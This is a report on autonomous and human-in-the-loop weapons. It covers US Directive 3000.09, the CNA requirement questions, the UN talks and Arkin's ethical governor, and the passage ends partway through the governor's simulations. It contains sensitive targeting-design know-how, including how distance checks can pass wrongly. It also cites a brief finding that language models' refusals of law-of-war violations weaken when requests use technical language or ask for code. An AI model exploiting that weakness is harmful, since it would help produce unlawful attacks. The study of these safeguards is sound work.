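# Traceability, safe states and explanation in autonomous and human-in-the-loop weapons

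## Human approval, human supervision and full autonomy

Autonomy in a weapon means that software does part of the work of finding and attacking a target without human intervention. The practice is older than present-day artificial intelligence. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives the example of the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980 and that a sailor can set to fire at incoming missiles by itself. A land mine is a cruder case, since nobody chooses who will step on it. Militaries want more autonomy because an enemy can jam the radio link to a remotely piloted aircraft, as the war in Ukraine has shown, and because software can process sensor data faster than people can.

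Most autonomous weapons still operate within narrow limits. Armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who can intervene, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC, which promotes international humanitarian law, or the law of war, also sees these limits loosening as militaries widen the range of targets, develop swarms and bring AI into targeting. Some of that AI only recommends targets to the people who order a strike.

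### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is the sequence from detecting a target to using force against it. The commander authorises the system's use and answers for it, and decides the area, the period and the kind of target before the engagement begins. The commander works within rules of engagement, which are a military's orders on when, where and against whom its personnel may use force. An operator uses or watches the system during the mission.

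During the search, sensors scan the area for heat, movement, shapes or radio signals. Identification compares what they detect with a target profile, which is a stored description of a type of object, such as the radar signal of a certain vehicle. It often produces a score for how well the two match. Selection then picks the object to strike. Identification and selection are separate steps, although people often treat them as one. For example, a system can identify five radars and select only the nearest. If the arrangement includes an approval step, that comes next, followed by the attack. Damage assessment then establishes what the weapon hit and who or what else was harmed. A munition that explodes on impact cannot supply that information, so the assessment usually depends on another aircraft, a satellite or people on the ground.

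| Step | Human-in-the-loop system | Supervised system | Fully autonomous system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Software searches; the operator may redirect it | Software searches; the operator watches | Software searches alone |
| Identification | Software proposes a match; the operator can check it | Software finds a match; the operator can object | Software finds a match alone |
| Selection | Software proposes a target; the operator accepts or rejects it | Software selects; the operator can cancel | Software selects alone |
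| Approval | The operator approves this particular attack | No approval; the operator can forbid the attack | No approval after activation |
| Attack | The weapon strikes after approval | The weapon strikes unless the operator stops it | The weapon strikes |
| Damage assessment | People check the result against what they approved | People check the result against what they watched | People may learn only now what the weapon attacked |

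If the operator is distracted, overloaded or cut off by jamming, a human-in-the-loop system does not attack because it has no approval, whereas a supervised system goes ahead with the attack. Supervision therefore protects people on the ground only if the operator notices an error, understands it and intervenes in time.

The arrangement can also change while a weapon is in use. A person normally controls the Phalanx directly and switches it to automatic mode when more missiles are coming in than a person can track, so the gun can move from one column of the table to another within a minute.

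Writers often describe these arrangements by the operator's place relative to a "loop" of decisions. Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives an example of each. With a homing munition the human is "in the loop", because an operator picks the target before launch. Missile defences have a human "on the loop", who can intervene. Loitering munitions, which circle over an area, can find and strike a target without human involvement; she counted four fully autonomous models in use in 2018, all of Israeli design. The homing munition fits its category awkwardly, because nobody approves what it does in the last part of its flight.

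### Where US policy draws the line

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, is an internal policy that defines two main categories of weapon. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This category includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks rather than a particular model of tank.

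The semi-autonomous category expressly includes "fire and forget" missiles. Suppose an operator selects an enemy warship and launches a missile at it from far away. The missile flies to the area, turns on its seeker (the sensor in its nose), locks on to a ship and hits it. Nobody approves the lock-on, and perhaps nobody could prevent it. The missile is still semi-autonomous because a person selected the warship and the crew followed procedures that make it likely that only this ship will be in the seeker's view. If a ferry has since sailed into view, the missile may hit the ferry, but its category does not change because the definition depends on what the weapon is intended to engage.

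The loop labels classify a weapon by a person's presence during the attack, while the directive classifies it by who picked the target, however long before. A supervised weapon therefore falls in the middle of the loop labels but is plainly autonomous under the directive.

Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, would stop using "loop" terms altogether. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive, and he writes that the omission was deliberate. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In his view, loop terms suggest that a human watches the weapon continuously, which has never been true even of ordinary guided missiles. He imagines a future air-to-air missile that uses computer vision to look for a target after launch, when nobody can overrule it. To Horowitz, the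 only difference from today's radar-guided missiles is that "the seeker used to identify the target is now smarter", because a commander has still authorised the use of force and an operator has still fired.

A person decides in both cases, but one has a specific aircraft in mind, while the other, if the missile really does its own searching, knows only the kind of aircraft it will attack. The ICRC is concerned that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. Requiring a person to approve each attack addresses this concern, at least in theory, so it is a useful way to distinguish human-in-the-loop systems from the rest.

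This vocabulary is not settled. The ICRC counts mines as simple autonomous weapons, while Directive 3000.09 does not apply to mines. The ICRC leaves decision-support software out of its definition, but CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update. Official usage also varies. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg account of unpublished US targeting doctrine from April 2026. In that account, a "human in the loop" system is one where "a human initiates actions". Most people would say that a weapon that finds a target by itself and then waits for human approval has a human in the loop, but it hardly fits that definition.

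The directive's wording may also change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days from June to update it. In mid-September, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still referred to the 2023 version.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Whatever the arrangement, three rules of the law of war govern every attack.

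Under the principle of distinction, the parties to a conflict must always tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives. They may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, and never at a fighter who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

Proportionality applies when an attack on a lawful target is likely to harm civilians. The attacker must not attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage are excessive compared with the military advantage.

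Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. They include checking what the target is, choosing a different weapon or time, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

These duties bind people, and the ICRC insists that people cannot pass them on to a machine. The level of human control affects when those people have to make their judgement. An operator who approves each attack can assess one target, in one place, at that moment. A commander who activates a fully autonomous system has to judge in advance, and on the ICRC's reading must consider every strike the weapon might make across the whole area and period in which it is active. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack by such a weapon begins, but its argument about timing is hard to avoid, because if nobody acts after activation, any human judgement has to come before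 it.

### Record, safe state, explanation

The system itself needs to support judgements that a person makes in advance or in a few seconds at a screen. The three requirements for that support are traceability, safe states and explanation.

Traceability means investigators can follow each decision back to the inputs, rules, software version and people that produced it, so that after a wrongful strike they can establish what went wrong.

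A safe state is the condition that people have judged least harmful among those the system can reach. The system must enter it when its instructions no longer determine what to do, so that it does not continue an attack that nobody foresaw or authorised.

An explanation shows the operator or commander why the system recommended or did something, in a form they can act on. Its purpose is to let them check the grounds for approving an attack or sending the weapon out again.

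Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 disputed the idea that a person's approval removes the need for traceability, safe states and explanation. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, as quoted by Military Times. She argued that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, added that with complex statistical systems it can be hard to reconstruct afterwards how a given recommendation was produced. Their testimony does not measure how often approval fails, but it identifies a way a human-in-the-loop system could go wrong even with its approval step intact. An operator could approve a strike on a civilian vehicle, and afterwards nobody, including the operator,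 could explain what the recommendation was based on.

### An invented example

This example uses an invented weapon and round numbers chosen for illustration. The weapon is a small munition that flies like an aircraft for up to 40 minutes and searches a 10 km by 10 km area for mobile air-defence radars. It may attack an object only if its software identifies it as such a radar with a confidence above 0.90. It may not attack anything within 500 m of a listed protected site, such as a hospital or a school, and planners enter the positions of these sites before launch. These limits are part of its predefined principles, which are the legal limits, rules of engagement and mission limits that people give a system before it acts. Version A needs an operator's approval for each attack, while version B can attack without it.

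Suppose the munition detects a signal 14 minutes into its flight. The software gives it a score of 0.93 for being an air-defence radar and places it inside the search area, 620 m from the nearest listed site. Version A sends the operator a proposal to attack and waits for an answer, while Version B attacks without approval. Neither version would have proceeded if the score had been 0.88 or the distance 430 m. Because both run the same checks and differ only in whether a person answers before the strike, comparing them can show the benefits and drawbacks of the approval step.

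A radar is about the easiest target for such a weapon because it is military by nature and reveals its position by transmitting. Even so, the limits cover less than they seem to. A circle with a radius of 500 m has an area of about 0.79 km², so each listed site excludes less than one per cent of the 100 km² that the munition searches. A family sheltering beside the radar would not be on the list. Salmanowitz cites a report that some existing loitering munitions detect and attack radars but cannot recognise civilians close by. The radar can also move, and at 30 km/h it covers 20 km in 40 minutes, twice the length of the search area. The commander who launches version B therefore cannot know what will be next to the radar when the munition finds it. An operator of version A might see the family, if the image is good enough and there is time to look at it.

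The threshold of 0.90 is a score that software computes. It corresponds to being right nine times in ten only if testers have checked the scores against real outcomes in conditions like those of the mission.

Under Directive 3000.09, version A would be semi-autonomous, since the munition only proposes targets and the operator selects each one. Version B would be autonomous, because "mobile air-defence radars" is a class of target, not a specific group. Adding a live video link and a stop button would make version B a supervised system, but it would still be autonomous. With the same software, version B could count as semi-autonomous if the commander sent it against one particular radar battery whose position scouts had just reported, and the crew took care that nothing else would be in the seeker's view, even though nobody would approve the strike after launch.

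## Official requirements and how they become testable

Several official texts require parts of traceability, safe states and explanation, mostly in general terms and sometimes under other names. The United States has Directive 3000.09 (2012 and 2023 editions) and five ethical principles for AI, which the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020. Governments at the United Nations are still working on a text about autonomous weapons, and nothing from those talks is in force.

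| Text | Recording | Fallback | Explanation | Whom it binds | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2012) | "Traceable feedback" on system status | End the engagement or seek operator input if it takes too long; on unmanned craft, semi-autonomous weapons may not pick new targets when the link fails | An interface that trained operators readily understand | The US defence department | The deputy secretary, for the senior review only, but not for its legal review |
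| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Auditable technologies and data sources | End the engagement or obtain operator input if it cannot stay within limits of time, area and other constraints | "Transparent feedback" on system status; technologies that relevant personnel can explain | The US defence department | The deputy secretary, for the senior review only |
| US AI principles (2020) | "Traceable": auditable methods, data sources and documentation | "Governable": the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves | Relevant personnel understand the technology | The US defence department | The directive has no waiver for them |
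| UN instrument on autonomous weapons | None in force | None in force | None in force | Nobody yet | Does not apply |

Some autonomous weapons must pass a senior review, a check by top officials, before formal development and again before the armed forces field them.

American allies use similar terms. NATO's 2021 AI strategy has one principle on explainability and traceability and another on governability. Joint Service Publication 936, from 2024, gives the UK defence ministry its instructions on dependable AI.

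None of the American texts in the table requires a weapon to log its decisions. The "traceable" principle applies to how people build and document AI. As reproduced in the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, it says that relevant personnel must understand the technology, its development and its operation, with the help of auditable data sources and design documents. Even if the maker of the munition in the example above gave investigators complete records of its training data and tests, they would still not know what the software detected 14 minutes into the flight, or which limits it checked before attacking.

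The "governable" principle also leaves open whether a person or the software must disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. It requires only that the ability to do so exists. The difference matters when a weapon is out of radio contact, because a remote operator cannot then deactivate it.

The directive also covers less than the principles do. It excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so software that only recommends targets may fall outside it, even though a wrong recommendation can lead to the same wrongful strike. The principles still apply to such software because they cover the department's AI in general. CSIS has proposed counting targeting software as a weapon system, which would bring it under the directive.

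### The two editions of Directive 3000.09

The 2012 edition was due to expire in November 2022 unless the Department of Defense renewed it. When the department announced the new edition in January 2023, it cited such a deadline as one reason, along with changes in the department and in the world. Breaking Defense reported that the text had grown from 15 pages to 24, with ethical principles, a flowchart and a new working group, but that experts thought it imposed no major new limits. That is a fair description of the whole, though several clauses on feedback, audit and fallback did change.

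In 2012 the Department of Defense required the interface to give operators "traceable feedback on system status", and in 2023 it changed "traceable" to "transparent". "Traceable" suggests that somebody can follow a message back to its cause, while "transparent" suggests that an operator can understand it at the time. This is only a reading of ordinary English, because the 2023 glossary defines neither word. Both versions concern system status, so a display of remaining fuel and link strength might satisfy either without showing why the software chose a target.

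In 2023 the department added a clause that goes further, requiring technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". People must be able to explain the technology, but the clause does not require the weapon to produce an explanation or anyone to explain a particular attack. An engineer who knows how the target recogniser works might be enough to meet the requirement, and an operator who has a few seconds to approve a strike may not count as "relevant personnel". The requirement also depends on the stakes, since the design must be "appropriate" to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement.

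The 2023 edition's fallback rule is stricter in two ways. Under the 2012 rule, a weapon that could not complete an engagement in the time its commander and operator intended had to end the engagement or "seek" further input from an operator. The 2023 rule adds the geographic area and other relevant constraints to the time limit. It also requires the weapon to "obtain" the input before it continues, so a weapon cannot send a question and carry on when nobody answers. Suppose strong wind carries version B of the munition out of its search area after 30 minutes of a 40-minute flight. The 2012 rule would not clearly stop an attack there, because the munition still has time left. The 2023 rule would, and because version B has no operator to ask, it would have to end the engagement.

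Other changes loosened the requirements. The 2012 edition expected tests and training to "ensure" that weapons behave as intended, whereas the 2023 edition expects "sufficient confidence". The new wording may only be more accurate, since no finite number of tests can guarantee how a weapon will behave in battle. The new definition of failure adds that minimising failures does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". The department accepts some risk of unintended engagements in return for effective weapons, so a designer could not simply make the munition hold its fire whenever there was doubt.

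#### The rule on lost communications

The 2012 edition contained one unusually concrete fallback rule for semi-autonomous weapons aboard unmanned craft. If communications degraded or failed, these weapons must not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

This rule does not appear in the 2023 edition, but other provisions keep parts of its effect. A weapon designed to choose its own targets once the link fails has an autonomous mode, and senior officials normally have to approve it. The general duty to end an engagement or obtain operator input still applies, and the definition of failure includes "communications degradation".

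The legal difference may be modest, because senior officials could already approve weapons that fell outside the standard policies in 2012. The loss is larger for engineers, because the old rule was almost a test procedure: cut the link, show the weapon a target that nobody has selected, and see whether it attacks. The remaining clauses are general, so somebody else has to devise that test.

#### Testing, review and waivers

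Both editions of the directive require testers to examine a weapon's operating states, which are variables that describe its condition, and the ways it can move from one state to another. If a software update added a state such as "link lost, circling" after the first round of operational tests, the 2012 edition required tests of the new state, while the 2023 edition requires them as the Pentagon's director of operational testing directs. The director also decides on the collection of system data after that first round. This data collection is the closest the directive comes to requiring records of a weapon in use, but its purpose is to check that later changes have not weakened safety features. The directive does not specify which data a weapon must store or for how long.

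Human-in-the-loop and fully autonomous weapons are subject to the same design clauses but a different approval process. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt from senior review, as are certain supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects. The 2023 edition extended the latter exemption to the defence of unmanned vehicles. Other autonomous weapons generally need approval from three top officials at each of the two stages. By the end of 2021, nine years after the department created this review, nobody had put forward a weapon that required it, according to *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study by the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA).

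The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2012 edition, the waiver could not remove the legal review. The 2023 edition's waiver clause omits that exception, but a separate section, which the waiver does not affect, still requires the military services to review each weapon's legality.

The waiver does not suspend the design clauses either, so even a weapon needed urgently should have auditable technology and a way to end an engagement. But it removes one occasion when officials outside the programme would check for them. Reviewers must verify compliance with the rule on ending engagements before they approve development, and must verify the transparent feedback before fielding. Their checklist does not list auditable and explainable technology, so they check for it only indirectly, when they verify that a weapon with AI is consistent with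 the AI principles.

### US policy since June 2026

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), or NSPM-11, was issued on 5 June 2026 and set a 90-day deadline for updating the directive. That deadline passed on 3 September, but as of early December the 2023 edition still appears to be the latest public version. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so some of the new policy may be classified.

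The memorandum, which gives some idea of what a revision might contain, requires AI in national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action. Robustness means that a system maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including conditions its designers did not intend it for. Both are relevant to safe states. The memorandum does not use the words "traceable", "auditable" or "explainable". It does not order the department to delete them from the directive, but the department would have no particular reason to strengthen them if it based a revision on the memorandum's list.

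One of its clauses bars any company from having the capability to disable an AI system that US forces depend on. This directly affects the design of a fallback, because a manufacturer could not keep control of a remote shutdown, even as a safety measure. The government would have to control any such switch.

The targeting doctrine of April 2026 points towards less human approval. Bloomberg's account, carried by NDTV, quotes a passage on "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would be supervised systems in this report's terms. The doctrine adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and a need for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide those guidelines.

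These passages come from a new chapter on the future of targeting and do not authorise any weapon. When asked about them, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official's statement is compatible with the doctrine if the official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes future practice.

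MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. Programmers who use AI to write or test software must record the models, versions and significant datasets. People must also review and approve any change that AI makes to safety-critical functions. The instruction covers national security systems, as ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* reports, so it probably applies to much weapon software. After a wrongful strike, these records could help investigators find out which tool wrote a faulty line of code, but they would not contain what the weapon detected or decided during the strike.

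The department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, is reorganising to buy autonomous weapons faster. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. The team preparing it will design a new buying process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists the team's next milestones, which include a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and initial operations by October 2027, but not an update of Directive 3000.09. The new command may therefore start work under rules that the president wanted replaced in September 2026.

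### The UN talks

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. None of its five protocols deals with autonomous weapons. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus. The report contains elements for a possible instrument but does not settle what legal form it would take (Prompt Media, *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială*, 2026). Campaigners saw this as enough to start negotiating a treaty. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three organisations called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous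 weapons and regulate the rest.

The CCW's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, did not agree on a binding instrument. It gave experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that, in a UN committee the month before, 163 states had supported negotiations.

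More than 100 states wanted a treaty, but Russia obstructed the talks and the United States opposed binding rules, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which draws on Guardian and Associated Press reports. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) also lists Israel among the opponents and says Russia's procedural objections led to some formal sessions being cancelled.

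If the instrument is only political, each government will decide for itself what data its weapons must store and when they must stop. A binding protocol would oblige only the states that join it, and the three states that oppose one, all major arms producers, could stay out. In the meantime, the existing law of war still applies to autonomous weapons (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

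### How CNA turned principles into questions

The wording of these texts makes them hard to enforce, even for an official who wants to. The directive calls for "appropriate" levels of human judgment, and many of its critics call for "meaningful" human control. Stumborg and colleagues at CNA, the US Navy's federally funded research centre, decline to take sides, partly because nobody can measure appropriateness or meaningfulness. Two Navy offices had asked CNA to work out what people should consider before letting a machine make a decision.

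The team collected concerns from almost 200 documents rather than starting from a theory of what matters. These included military doctrine, national AI strategies and publications by groups that want to ban autonomous weapons. Some of the material covered civilian technology, such as self-driving cars and algorithms for loans and parole. The team included facial recognition because, like autonomous weapons, it picks one object out of many for further action, and because it had already harmed people.

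This gave a spreadsheet of 4,641 concerns. Analysts searched it for duplicates by keyword, compared the candidates by hand, and split entries that contained more than one idea. They deleted concerns that autonomy does not introduce, that were neither legal nor ethical, or that nobody could measure, test or act on. They phrased the rest as questions and grouped similar ones, which produced 565 questions in 13 groups. The groups cover topics such as shared terminology, legal accountability, the length and area of a mission, audit logs, loss of control, and the work that operators and machines do together.

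The team then sent the list to specialists across the department, from those who review weapons before development to the naval squadrons that first try out unmanned craft, and incorporated their comments where it could.

Deleting the items nobody could test made the list useful to engineers, but it also narrowed the range of ethical concerns the list covered. Some opponents of autonomous weapons believe that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. No test result could answer that objection, so this step would presumably have removed it and kept a narrower concern about accuracy.

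CNA intended the questions for commanders and for officials who buy weapons. Commanders could use them as a checklist before a mission. Officials could turn a question into a "shall" statement, the usual form of a requirement in a contract. The supplier then has to meet that requirement, and a tester can check whether the supplier has done so.

CNA also proposed making "the presence of ethical use enablers" a mandatory key performance parameter. In US defence procurement, a key performance parameter is an attribute, such as range or accuracy, that is so important that officials copy it word for word into the programme's baseline. It must be measurable and testable, and it normally has a threshold, the minimum acceptable value, and an objective, the value the buyer hopes for. CNA's proposal would give features that support lawful and ethical use the same standing, so a manager could not easily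 trade them away to save weight or money. However, requiring only the "presence" of these features is a weakness, because a weapon can have a log that omits crucial data or a warning light that operators ignore. The parameter would also need to specify how well each feature must perform.

### One question with a pass mark

One of CNA's questions is "Can the IAS communicate system malfunctions to the human operator?" IAS stands for intelligent autonomous system. As it stands, a supplier could answer yes on the strength of one successful demonstration. The following requirement is an invented illustration for version A of the munition, whose operator approves each attack:

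*While the data link is working, the system shall show a correct fault message on the operator's screen within 2 seconds of any fault on the agreed list. It shall do so in at least 95 per cent of cases (threshold) and preferably in 99 per cent (objective).*

The question had no list of faults, no time limit and no success rate, and each needed a decision. The requirement also needs a rule for how much testing is enough. Suppose testers draw faults at random from the list and trigger them one after another. If the true success rate were exactly 95 per cent, the probability that *n* independent trials would all succeed is 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.0485 for 59 trials. The pass mark could therefore be 59 correct messages in 59 trials, because a system with a true success rate of 95 per cent or lower would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing.

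A single miss would fail the system. Allowing for one miss takes 93 trials, and the testers must choose that plan before they start, because adding trials until the result looks good proves little. Demonstrating 99 per cent with the same confidence takes 299 trials without a miss, about five times as many as the lower figure requires when no misses are allowed. Whoever sets the figure has to weigh the extra testing against the risk of more faults that operators never hear about. CNA's method shows where such a number belongs but does not specify its value.

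Version A could pass this test and still be dangerous. The requirement applies only while the link works, so jamming would suspend it when the operator most needs to know what is happening. A second requirement could fill this gap by having the munition send a status signal every second and the screen show a warning after three seconds of silence. Misidentification is harder to deal with. If the software gives a civilian weather radar a score of 0.93, no component has failed and no fault message appears, so the number of false identifications needs a separate test.

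In version B, there may be no one watching the screen after launch. If no one is, the answer to CNA's question is no, and under CNA's approach the commander must reduce the risk another way or accept it. A requirement for version B might specify what the munition does when it detects a fault, since no one would see a message.

### What the method does not settle

CNA insists that its questions are matters to consider and that not every system has to satisfy all of them. Its example is logs of what a system did during a mission, which may be difficult or impossible to require of a disposable craft. Version B is disposable because it destroys itself when it attacks. If the programme has no money for reliable communications, the developers pass the risk on to the people who use the weapon. CNA's flexibility is realistic, but it conflicts somewhat with the proposal for a mandatory parameter.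 Somebody has to choose which questions are mandatory for a given weapon, and a programme manager with a tight budget has an incentive to choose the easy ones.

CNA did not rank its 565 questions, so the list offers little help with that selection to a user who has time for only 50. CNA gave two sound reasons for not ranking them. A question's importance depends on the mission, and the number of documents that raise a concern is a poor measure of its importance. For example, only two documents mentioned the ability to recognise an act of surrender, which is obviously important in many battles, while the basic principles of the law of war came up often because authors were repeating the same source.

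Some of the specialists' comments conflicted, and some specialists objected to questions that contradicted their own organisation's position. CNA kept those questions because it wanted a comprehensive list drawn from people who disagree. The list includes ideas from both supporters of human judgment and supporters of human control. CNA had no authority to resolve such disputes. It recommended that the department do so and maintain an official version of the list, with as much of it public as possible.

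The study has no binding authority, and it states that it does not represent the position of the department or the Navy. That authority belongs to the under secretary for research and engineering and the chief digital and AI officer, whom the 2023 directive requires to work together on "concrete, testable requirements" for the AI principles. The directive sets them no deadline and does not mention CNA's list.

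## Predefined principles in a form a machine can apply

Officers and lawyers write rules of engagement for other people to read. A weapon can apply such a rule only after somebody has turned it into code, data or training that affects what the software does. Storing the text in the munition's memory has no effect unless the control software uses it. Several people have already decided what the rule means before the software compares two numbers in flight.

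### From an order to a check

The example munition's 500 m limit might have started as an order in words: "Do not attack targets near hospitals or schools." The commander's legal adviser first has to decide what the order covers, such as whether a clinic with four beds counts as a hospital and whether a school still counts when it is empty all summer. The staff also have to turn "near" into a distance, which depends partly on how far the warhead throws fragments. In this example, they chose 500 m and drew up their list of sites from maps and aid organisations' reports.

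An engineer then writes the rule as a formal condition. Let *x* be the target's position, *L* the list of sites and *d* the distance between two points:

*Permit an attack only if d(x, s) ≥ 500 m for every site s in L.*

This is a statement in predicate logic, a formal language for saying that something is true of every object in a set, or of at least one. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who has tried to build the law of war into robots, told Robohub that much of his group's work used such logic. He said the logic need not be deep because the material is so explicit in many cases.

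The engineer made new choices in writing this condition, such as treating a hospital as a point. If the building is 200 m across and planners list its centre, the nearest wall may be 100 m closer to the target than the software calculates. The target's position is also an estimate. If the 620 m the software calculated in the earlier example can be wrong by 150 m, the true distance from the radar to the hospital wall could be as little as 620 − 100 − 150 = 370 m, and the check would still pass. A more cautious engineer would store the outline of each site and subtract the possible error before comparing, and the check would then reject the same attack. Both programs implement the same sentence, and a tester who tried targets only at 300 m and 900 m would not notice the difference.

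The result of the check also goes out of date, because a radar moving at 30 km/h covers about 170 m in 20 seconds. If the operator of version A takes that long to answer, the software should run the check again before the strike. Version B has no such delay, although the radar can still move during the final dive.

### Where a rule can be stored

The 500 m rule is an explicit constraint that the software checks before each attack, and it blocks any attack that would break the rule. If the system stores the details, investigators can later see which version of the rule it applied, to which inputs and with what result. Some older weapons worked in roughly this way. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes US weapons that compared what their sensors detected with a library of approved targets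 and did not attack without a match. Their designers also limited the search area and the search time.

Developers can instead train a neural network on examples, such as images of ambulances that it must not classify as targets. Training spreads the rule's effect across a very large number of numerical weights. After a strike, investigators can examine the training data and past test results and rerun the same image to see whether the output repeats, but they cannot normally identify the step at which the network applied the rule. Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) raises the same difficulty about the safeguards that AI companies build into their products. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a safeguard works or exists mainly on paper unless they know how the company trains and calibrates the system and how somebody might override it.

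A commander's staff can include the rules of engagement in the instructions to a language model (software trained to produce text), which makes the rules easy to update. A log of the exact instructions and the model's answer proves that the model received the rule, but not that the rule determined the answer. In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) tested eight language models on requests that openly violated the law of war. A standard written safety instruction improved how most models explained their refusals, but weaknesses remained when requests used technical language or asked for code.

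Designers can combine these methods. For example, a trained network might identify the target, a language model might draft the plan, and a separate program with explicit constraints might make the final decision.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin's "ethical governor" is a program of that last kind. He described a prototype in 2009 with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, with support from the US Army Research Office. The name comes from the mechanical governor that James Watt used to keep a steam engine within its limits. The program sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the controls that carry them out, and every lethal action must pass through it.

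Just Security's *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, a summary of Arkin's 2009 book, describes the governor as one of four parts of a larger design. Another part restricts which actions the robot can choose in the first place, and an "ethical adaptor" reviews actions afterwards and updates the constraints. Arkin had weapons like version B in mind. In a paper for UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, he took lethal autonomy to mean the ability to attack "without human initiation nor confirmation". He still considered a human to be in the loop "at the highest level", because people give the robot its mission.

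Each constraint in the prototype is a record with a type (prohibition or obligation), the rule's origin, a short and a full description in ordinary language, a class, a switch that makes it active or inactive, and a logical form. The prohibition on attacking cultural property, for example, has the logical form "target discriminated AND target within proximity of cultural landmark", where "discriminated" means identified with enough certainty. If both parts are true, the prohibition applies. Constraints from the law of war are kept in a long-term store, which nobody can change without two-key permission. The rules of engagement for a mission are kept in a short-term store.

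The governor runs its checks in a fixed order:

1. The robot must have authority to use lethal force, there must be military necessity, and a person must have assumed responsibility.
2. The certainty of identification must exceed a threshold that people set before the mission.
3. No active prohibition may apply.
4. At least one active obligation must apply, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged".
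5. The program must find a weapon and a release point that keep the expected harm within an acceptable level.

The fourth check makes the design stricter than a list of bans, because the absence of a prohibition is not enough to permit an attack. If any rule check fails, a component called the lethality permitter blocks the attack and the robot continues its mission. The governor also reports which constraint failed, so the planning software or a commander can look for another course of action. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the program is meant to notify friendly forces to take a prisoner.

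The last check is the program's version of proportionality. People rank the military necessity of a target from 1 to 5, and a table gives the collateral damage that each rank allows. Rank 1 allows none, rank 2 allows low damage, ranks 3 and 4 allow medium damage, and rank 5 allows high damage, so no category is ruled out at that rank. Arkin's team called these values purely hypothetical. The software only looks up an answer that someone entered in the table and never assesses whether harm is excessive.

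#### What the simulations showed

The team tested the governor on a simulated unmanned aircraft. In one of the two scenarios they described in detail, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery inside an area where the aircraft could attack. The control software issued a strike command, and the governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. The constraint's text includes historic monuments and buildings devoted to religion, art and science, but not cemeteries. A person had interpreted the constraint to cover the cemetery before the simulation began.

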